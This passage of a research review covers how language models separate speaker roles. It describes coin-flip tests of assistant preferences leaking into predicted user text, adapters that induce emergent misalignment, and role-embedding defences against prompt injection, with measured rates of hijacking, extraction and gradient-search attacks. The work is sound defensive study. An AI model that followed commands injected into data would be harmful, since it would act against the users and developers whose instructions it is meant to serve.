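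Nothing in the text makes heads more likely than tails, so a neutral predictor would give them even odds. Claude continued this example with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues then made 50 variants by pairing each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it disprefers, and assigning each pair to heads and tails both ways. Claude gave a substantially higher probability to the side with the preferred task, while its pretrained version usually stayed near 50 per cent.

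The coin is useful because the user doesn't choose the outcome. A model might predict that an ordinary request will be harmless simply because most users make harmless requests, but that wouldn't explain biased predictions of a coin toss. People do sometimes misreport a toss to get the result they want, but pretraining text presumably includes such people, and the pretrained model still treated the coin as fair.

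### Four hundred tosses on open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 13 open chat models and their pretrained versions. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks made 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, for a total of 400 items. If p(heads) and p(tails) are the model's probabilities for the two words, then

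q = p(heads) / (p(heads) + p(tails))

P(harmless) is q if heads leads to the harmless task and 1 − q if tails does. The bias is the average of P(harmless) − P(harmful) over all 400 items, so a fair coin gives 0 and a coin that always leads to the harmless task gives 1.

If a model gives heads a 70 per cent chance whatever the tasks are, P(harmless) is 0.7 in half of the items and 0.3 in the other half, so the bias is zero. A tendency to favour whichever task comes first cancels out in the same way.

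The pretrained models stayed near zero, apart from a mild bias in the largest, Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the chat models favoured the harmless task. Nguyen gives exact figures for six of them:

| Chat model | Bias | Average chance given to the harmless task | Correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.078 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.235 | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.662 | 83% | 0.41 |
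| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.584 | 79% | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.257 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.577 | 79% | 0.47 |

Within each family, larger models generally had a stronger bias, although here Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model showed a stronger bias than the 32-billion one. Gemma-3-4B is a clearer exception because it slightly favoured the harmful task, a result Nguyen could reproduce but not explain.

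The last column comes from a separate test of whether the bias reflects the assistant's own preference. Nguyen asked the six models which task in each pair they would rather perform. They always chose the harmless one, but by different margins, and pairs with a wider margin tended to produce a stronger bias in the coin. The correlation was statistically significant in five of the six models. Such a correlation would be expected if the assistant's preference carried over into the user's turn. But both measures might also depend on how shocking the harmful task sounds, so the correlation alone can't establish that one causes the other.

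### The bias without a chat template

Nguyen ran the test both in plain text and with the model's chat template. The template version opened the user's message with a marker but didn't close it, so the model was still predicting the user's words. The bias appeared in both formats, and the template didn't consistently make it stronger, so special tokens can't be what produces it.

The plain text still looks like a chat, however, because someone asks "you" to perform a task and the prompt, as Nguyen prints it, begins with the word "Human". Yun and colleagues found that plain role words could produce part of a model's assistant style, so they might also be enough to bring out its preferences. By contrast, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file. Nguyen has not yet tested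 whether the bias persists when the coin and the tasks belong to other people.

The version with the template is more informative about what role markers do, because the marker identifies the user as the speaker. Most of the chat models still favoured the outcome that the assistant would prefer, so the user marker doesn't confine the assistant's preferences to the assistant's own messages.

The coin-flip result could mean that the model has mistaken the user for the assistant, or that it represents the speaker correctly but still expects events to turn out as the assistant would like. The test measures only the prediction, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

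### When the bias appears in training

To find out which stage of training produces the bias, Nguyen tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model. The bias was about +0.10 in the pretrained model, changed little during supervised fine-tuning, and rose to +0.40 during preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged in plain text but increased it with the chat template. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that OLMo-3's response to its own text also stopped depending on the assistant marker during preference optimisation.

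OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model of the same size, went through the same sequence of stages but stayed close to its pretrained value throughout. Nguyen suggests that the preference data explains the difference. The Instruct model's data consists of ranked chat replies, which contain information about how an assistant should behave. The Think model's data contrasts the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoner on reasoning tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and nobody has trained one of them on the other's preference data to check.

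The pretrained model also had a stronger bias internally than in its output. Nguyen converted the internal state after each layer directly into a prediction, a technique called the logit lens. In the pretrained OLMo, the bias reached +0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through the network, and the final layers then reduced it to +0.10. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this internal bias. It returned after preference optimisation, peaking at about +0.60, and much more of it reached the output. The model therefore had some tendency to favour the harmless task before it had any training as an assistant.

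### Fine-tuning on bad advice

If the bias comes from the assistant's preferences, changing those preferences should change the bias, even without any training on user text. Nguyen tested this with existing LoRA adapters that give a model harmful tendencies. In their training data, the assistant answers ordinary requests with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Such narrow training tends to make a model behave badly in other areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

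On Llama-3.1-8B, the sports and finance adapters reversed the bias, to −0.14 and −0.17 respectively, and the medical adapter removed it. On Qwen2.5-14B, the sports and finance adapters reduced it from +0.62 to +0.11. The reduction was modest on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

These results are evidence against the idea that post-training only taught the models what users are like. The user messages in the adapters' training data were harmless, so a model that learned about users from them should have had no reason to expect more harmful tasks. Nguyen makes a similar point about ordinary safety training, in which users make many harmful requests. The predictions of a model that learned about users from that data should lean towards the harmful task, but the opposite happened.

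Llama's reversal is more informative than Qwen's fall towards zero, even though Llama's bias was small to begin with. A fall towards zero could also happen if fine-tuning generally weakened the earlier training. Nguyen reports no comparison with adapters trained on good advice, which would show how much of the fall comes from the harmful content.

### A character that spreads or a changed predictor

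Nguyen describes two interpretations of the bias. In the first, the network is still a neutral predictor that can play many characters, including the assistant, but post-training has given the assistant so much influence that its traits affect how the network predicts other speakers. Marks and colleagues call this "persona leakage". In the second, post-training has changed the predictor itself, so the whole model favours certain outcomes and the preference does not belong to a separate assistant character.

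Nguyen's data are consistent with the bias being either a trait of the assistant character or a general tendency in the predictor. The bias builds up late in the network, from about the middle in Llama-3.1-8B and in roughly the last quarter of the layers in the Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-14B, an adapter that can write to the internal states along only one direction per edited matrix still removes about half of the bias. Either a character trait or a general tendency could well have such a simple form.

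The observations of Marks and colleagues are also mixed. The cat poem suggests that a chat model without chat formatting still predicts text much as a pretrained model would, which is hard to reconcile with a thorough change in the predictor. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text wasn't a dialogue and included no assistant. Marks and colleagues also suggest that a model may have learned to predict stories in which things generally go the way the assistant prefers. That would explain the coin result without giving the user any of the assistant's traits.

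Nguyen proposes testing models trained to have different characters, to see whether the bias changes with the character. This might not settle the question, because training each character could also change the predictor differently. Keeping the weights fixed and assigning the character in the system message might be more informative. The bias should then change with the character if it belongs to the character, and mostly stay the same if it is built into the predictor.

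### A direction for writing like a user

The assistant's traits also appear when a model plays the user. Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, which are language models told to act as customers or students. These simulators tend to cooperate until the task is done, whereas real people get confused, lose patience and leave. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for an internal signal that could correct this behavior.

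They took 720 real conversations and had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on each one twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then averaged the difference between the internal states at the first token of the two reflections:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_user − h_assistant)

N is the number of conversations. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so most of what relates to its topic should cancel out, leaving what Jeong and colleagues call the user role vector.

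Steering along this vector made the model write more like a user even when it wasn't told to act as one. When it wrote requests for given tasks, its score for brevity, informality and gradual disclosure of information rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the score to 1.05. The vector also pointed away from most of 20 assistant-like traits, such as being accommodating or cooperative, though the similarities were small.

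The results were less convincing in longer conversations. Jeong and colleagues had the model play a struggling mathematics student and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages with | Real students | Simulator, no steering | Simulator, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
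| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made the simulator misunderstand nearly as often as real students do, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and hardly changed how many excess questions the simulator asked. Overall similarity to the real conversations rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. When the prompt also described a particular student's writing style, strong steering made the simulator less like that student.

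The vector doesn't show that the model has learned what the user marker means, and may instead represent a way of writing that the model knows from pretraining. Both reflections are the model's own replies, so they differ in perspective but not in marker. For the same reason, assistant-like behaviour is less surprising in a simulator than in the coin-flip test, where the template marks the predicted words as the user's.

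### Reactions that begin during the user's message

A model's internal states can also contain assistant-related content while it is still reading a user's message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an Anthropic chat model and its pretrained version, using the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how much an internal state raises the probability of each word, either immediately or later in the text, so its readout can include words that the model may use in its reply.

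In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the chat model's top predictions included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" when it was 8,000, a serious overdose. The pretrained model's top predictions were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

Gurnee and colleagues also wrote nine prompts in which the user mentions a bereavement while asking about something practical. Both models replied with sympathy. In the chat model, words such as "sorry" and "grief" already ranked highly during the user's message, while the pretrained model mostly represented them only after the reply had begun. The sample is small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in other kinds of prompt.

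A chat model may be able to use its internal states at the user's words to prepare the assistant's response, because it no longer needs to predict what the user will say. If a user mentions an overdose, for example, starting to assess it before the assistant's turn is useful and doesn't mean that the model has confused the speakers. But this preparation makes probes harder to interpret, because assistant-like content in the states at a user message may come from preparing the reply, even if the model doesn't take the assistant to be the message's author.

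This might also explain the biased coin. If the assistant's objection to the harmful task is already present when the user is about to report the toss, it could affect the prediction of the next word. To test this, researchers would have to remove the objection from the internal states and measure the odds again.

### The current speaker and the other speaker

Another Anthropic study found internal signals that depend on whose turn it is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each had a randomly chosen emotion. They measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented both emotions during each speaker's turn, which gave four sets of directions:

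| Whose emotion | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two sets for the current speaker, one for the human and one for the assistant, were very similar. The two sets for the other speaker also resembled each other, but they were nearly orthogonal to those for the current speaker. So the model seems to represent "the current speaker is angry" and "the other speaker is angry" differently, and to use the same two representations for both roles. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no significant representations specific to the human or the assistant.

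This doesn't contradict the self-index of Li and colleagues, who tested different models and looked at neutral text instead of emotions. The two sets of directions could also partly reflect where an emotion is expressed rather than which speaker has it. The current speaker's emotion is usually expressed in the words the model is reading, while the other speaker's comes from earlier or later turns.

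If preferences work like emotions here, a trait learned in the assistant's turns could easily spread to the user's. Post-training might strengthen a signal for "the current speaker prefers harmless tasks", which the model would then also use when the user is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with emotion directions changes which activities the model prefers, so emotions and preferences are connected. But they didn't examine preferences separately for each speaker, and the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so this could be only part of the explanation.

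## Marking every token with its role

Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on shortcuts because role markers are too weak a signal. If so, models should separate roles better when every token carries its own sign of the role. Researchers have tried several ways of adding such a sign, each of which also tests the hypothesis.

### A gap in the numbering

Wang and colleagues changed the position IDs again, this time during training. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, adds a fixed amount d to the position IDs of the user tokens and leaves those of the system tokens unchanged. In their example, the system message "Extract verbs from input" occupies positions 0 to 8, including its markers, so the user message starts at 9 + d instead of 9. With d = 512, the user's first word, "Translate", is at position 524 instead of 12.

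The gap changes little within a message, because Llama and similar models use position numbers only through the distance between two tokens. If token i attends to token j, that distance is

(i + d) − (j + d) = i − j, when both are user tokens

(i + d) − j = (i − j) + d, when i is a user token and j a system token

They fine-tuned both models on the initial data, in which the type of task still revealed the role. The table shows how often each model kept to its system task under attack.

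| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, markers trained too | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, markers trained too | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

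The gap helped most on Tensor Trust extraction, where training the markers' embeddings had done almost nothing. Llama did five points worse with the gap on Gandalf Summarization, but that is a difference of only about six messages. The gap also had little effect on harmless inputs. Llama judged 96 to 97 per cent of ordinary password attempts correctly with a gap and 98 per cent without one, and Gemma judged all of them correctly either way.

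So a stronger signal helps, as the hypothesis predicts. But the swapped-role examples with ordinary numbering raised both of Llama's Tensor Trust scores much more.

Combining the gap with the swapped-role data made both models more resistant to filler before the key instruction. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely less on the position shortcut, but the gap may instead have made the shortcut more accurate. Suppose a model treats everything within a few hundred positions of the start as an instruction. Without a gap, a little filler pushes the key instruction towards positions where user text appeared in training. With a gap of 512, user text is never near the start, so the same rule still works with a good deal of filler. Testing with system messages much longer than the gap would show whether the model still follows this rule.

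### A vector added to each token

A more direct method is to add the role to the token itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave the network a second table of vectors, with one entry for each role. If xₘ is the token at position m and hₘ its role, the network receives

eₘ = E_tok[xₘ] + E_seg[hₘ]

E_tok is the usual table of token embeddings. E_seg has four rows, one each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. With 4,096-entry vectors, E_seg adds only 16,384 parameters.

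The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions, some of which come with a text to work on. In the tests, each attack inserted a command to print a certain word into this text. The table gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, averaged over 17 kinds of attack.

| Training data | Plain-text labels | Plain-text labels and role vectors | Special markers | Special markers and role vectors |
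|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 24.8% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 51.0% |
| Attacks included | 90.0% | 94.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The first row doesn't fit the weak-signal hypothesis well. With plain-text labels, the role vectors marked every token of the data correctly, but the model became no more resistant. The vectors helped only when combined with special markers, where they doubled the score. Wu and colleagues recommend using both but don't explain why the vectors don't help without the markers. Perhaps the model didn't learn to use the vectors because nothing in the attack-free training data required a role signal.

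The vectors hardly affected ordinary performance. In runs without attacks, the win rate changed by less than one point on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

On a larger and more varied dataset, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with and without role vectors. The vectors raised resistance to prompt injection by 5 to 25 points, depending on the training data and the type of attack. When GPT-4o repeatedly revised the attacks, the vectors raised resistance from 40 to 57 per cent in one model, from 13 to 35 in another and from 65 to 70 in a third. They did not help against stronger adaptive attacks on the model's safety training, and no model resisted more than 4 per cent of those.

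To see whether the models used the vectors, the researchers gave some tokens the wrong one. When they gave the system message the user's vector, the win rate of the model trained on ordinary conversations fell from 65 to 51 per cent. With no system message, the win rate was 64 per cent, so the model was evidently using the vector and treating the mislabelled text as part of the request.

Giving outside data the user's vector removed only a third of the improvement that role vectors had brought to the same model. The model resisted a simple attack in 64 per cent of cases without role vectors, 82 per cent with the right ones and 76 per cent with the user's vector on the data. Only a twentieth of its training examples separated the user's request from the data, so it may never have learned much difference between the two vectors. In a model also trained on attacks, the wrong vector lowered resistance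 by ten percentage points, leaving it below that of the version without role vectors.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the embeddings without adding any parameters. Their method distinguishes two roles, instructions and data. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding, and a data token has its embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation R works on pairs of entries:

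R(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, because

x · Rx = −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₃x₄ + x₄x₃ + … = 0

The word "delete" in a user's request and the word "delete" in an e-mail thus enter the network as two perpendicular vectors. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried eight angles up to 180 degrees, where the data vector is the exact opposite of the instruction vector. An angle of 90 degrees gave the best separation.

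They trained six pretrained models on a version of Alpaca without any attacks. For the main test they inserted an unrelated harmless command either into the instruction or into the data. The separation score is

S = (commands followed in the instruction and ignored in the data) / (commands followed in the instruction)

Utility is the share of commands in the instruction that the model followed. All versions had special markers around both parts and a prompt explaining which was which.

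| Model | Separation, markers only | Separation, role vectors | Separation, rotation | Utility, markers only | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Rotation also raised separation on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but utility fell from 70 to 63 per cent on Llama and from 45 to 25 per cent on Mistral. Mistral's 44-point gain in separation is therefore based on the quarter of commands that it still followed.

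The role vectors did badly here, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, most sharply on Llama-2-13B. Both groups trained that model on attack-free Alpaca data with special markers and tested it with the same family of injected commands. In the four main attacks, Wu and colleagues found that role vectors lowered the success rate from 49 to 34 per cent, while Zverev and colleagues found a drop from 45 to 44 per cent. Zverev and colleagues used reference answers from a different model and chose the training settings differently. These differences may be enough to determine whether a model learns to use an optional signal.

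Rotation also made attacks succeed less often, though the effect varied by test and model. On BIPIA, a benchmark of commands hidden in e-mails, web pages and other texts, the average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, and it fell in every model. On the test with commands at both the start and the end of the data, the average fell from 45 to 36 per cent, but Qwen3 and Mistral account for nearly all of the drop. The other four models averaged 50 per cent before and 49 after.

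### Reading the rotated model

Zverev and colleagues also fitted a linear probe at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts in which half of the data passages were themselves instructions. This comes close to a test that Ye and colleagues did not run, in which a probe is fitted on text whose style contradicts its role. In Llama 3.1 8B with rotation, the probe was 100 per cent accurate at the input and stayed the most accurate throughout the network. With role vectors, it also started at 100 per cent, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about that of the model with markers only.

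Perfect accuracy at the input is expected, since the researchers put the signal there. It is more interesting that the rotation persists, because a network could learn to undo it in its first layers. To check whether it did, the researchers compared the final token's internal state with that of the marker-only model. The cosine similarity rose from about zero to 0.8 by layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. With role vectors, it exceeded 0.9, so the network kept less of the change they introduced.

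For a second probe, the researchers fitted a direction to represent "this is an instruction". In the marker-only model, 39 per cent of the tokens in commands hidden in the data scored positive on it, compared with 15 per cent in the rotated model. Some of this difference may come from the fitting, because the examples of non-instructions used for the rotated model had rotated embeddings, so the direction could partly be measuring the rotation.

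Their intervention is better evidence that the model uses the role signal. In the trained model, they restored the unrotated embeddings for only the hidden command, leaving its words, position and surrounding markers the same. The model then followed the command almost twice as often. Few edits in the research on roles change so little besides the role.

The model may follow rotated commands less often simply because it reads rotated text less well, which would be a less interesting result than the researchers hope for. AlpacaEval scores stayed roughly level, but only 208 of the benchmark's 805 questions include data, so most involve no rotated text. Detailed questions about a long rotated document would better test whether the model understands text whose commands it doesn't follow.

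### The same signal at every layer

If role information fades on its way through the network, another solution is to supply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, did this before their work on where reasoning models lose the hierarchy. If xᵢⱼ is the internal state of token i on entering layer j, and kᵢ is the token's rank, the network computes

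x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Each layer has its own table Sⱼ, and there is one more after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three ranks, the tables hold 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers, or about 400,000, which is 0.005 per cent of the model's parameters. The ranks are for instructions, data and the model's reply. System and user instructions share the top rank, so the method as tested can't help a model choose between a developer's instructions and a user's.

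They trained three pretrained models on ordinary instructions and then on examples with injected commands. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time against every method. The methods differed only under an attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for effective text.

| Model | Final training | Markers | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
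| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Repeating the signal lowered the success rate in every row, by a factor of 1.4 to 9.3 compared with the better alternative. The search ran longer on the models trained on preferences, so the upper and lower halves aren't comparable. Answer quality mostly held up, falling by 4.2 per cent in the worst case.

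The order of the columns is consistent with the signal weakening with depth, but Kariyappa and Suh didn't probe the internal states to check. The order could also arise because a vector in every layer gives training many more places to adjust the model's behaviour. The role vectors start as small random numbers. On Qwen, whose internal states are much larger than Llama's, they worked poorly until the researchers made them five times bigger, which suggests that signal strength matters.

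### Whether memorised attacks explain the gains

A model can score well against attacks by recognising them, as Wang and colleagues' pilot suggested. Kariyappa and Suh's models could have done this, because their training data contained two of the four fixed attacks, always at the end of the data. This doesn't explain the differences between the encodings, which all had the same training, but it makes the near-perfect scores on fixed attacks weak evidence that the models learned roles.

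Wu and colleagues trained models on attacks placed at the end of the data. These models resisted more than 99 per cent of the four main attacks when the injected command was also at the end. When commands appeared at both the start and the end, resistance fell to 83 per cent with markers alone and 90 per cent with both markers and role vectors. The vectors reduced the models' dependence on the pattern they had seen in training but did not remove it. Models that use markers can also learn to resist a wider range of attacks if the training data are more varied. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes a method called MetaSec, which adds a data role to the chat template and trains with injected commands at random positions. The paper includes role vectors among the methods it uses for comparison.

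The position gap and the rotation both improved results when the fine-tuning data contained no attacks, and Wu and colleagues found the same for role vectors. These gains therefore can't come from memorising attacks during fine-tuning.

The separation test adds a second safeguard by putting the same harmless command in both roles, so a model that ignored all such commands would lose utility. Kariyappa and Suh also ran this test and found that, after preference training, repeating the signal at every layer gave the best separation and utility of the methods compared. But moving a command from instruction to data also moves it later in the text, so a high score alone could reflect order rather than role. The embedding swap by Zverev and colleagues rules out order as the whole explanation, but neither role-vector method has an equally clean test of a hidden command.

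### A signal that nobody can forge

Role vectors and rotations have a clear advantage over markers because users cannot imitate them by typing. Edelman and colleagues' models often treated typed imitations of markers as real ones. With role vectors or rotations, the application's software assigns the role, so an imitation marker in an e-mail enters the network as data, like the rest of the e-mail.

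Marking every token settles which role each one has, provided that the software can identify where the text came from. Zverev and colleagues assume an application such as an e-mail program, where the user's request and the e-mails arrive separately. But when someone pastes a web page into a chat, the whole page arrives as user text, and even a perfect signal would label it that way.

Models have to learn what a role label means through training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research direction, where the challenge is to make labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". In the attack-free experiment, role vectors with plain-text labels had little effect. Even when better methods give models a clear signal, they don't always act on it. Every data token in the rotated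 models has an unmistakable embedding, yet Qwen2.5 still followed over a third of the hidden commands that it would have followed as instructions. The gradient search could change an attack's words but not their rank, and still succeeded in up to 23 per cent of cases against the strongest encoding.

What the models learn from the signal may also be narrow. These studies almost entirely measure whether a model obeys a command, not whether it believes the facts in the same text, and their largest model has 13 billion parameters. Rotated embeddings would make belief easy to test, because a researcher could change the role of a factual claim without changing its words, position or markers.
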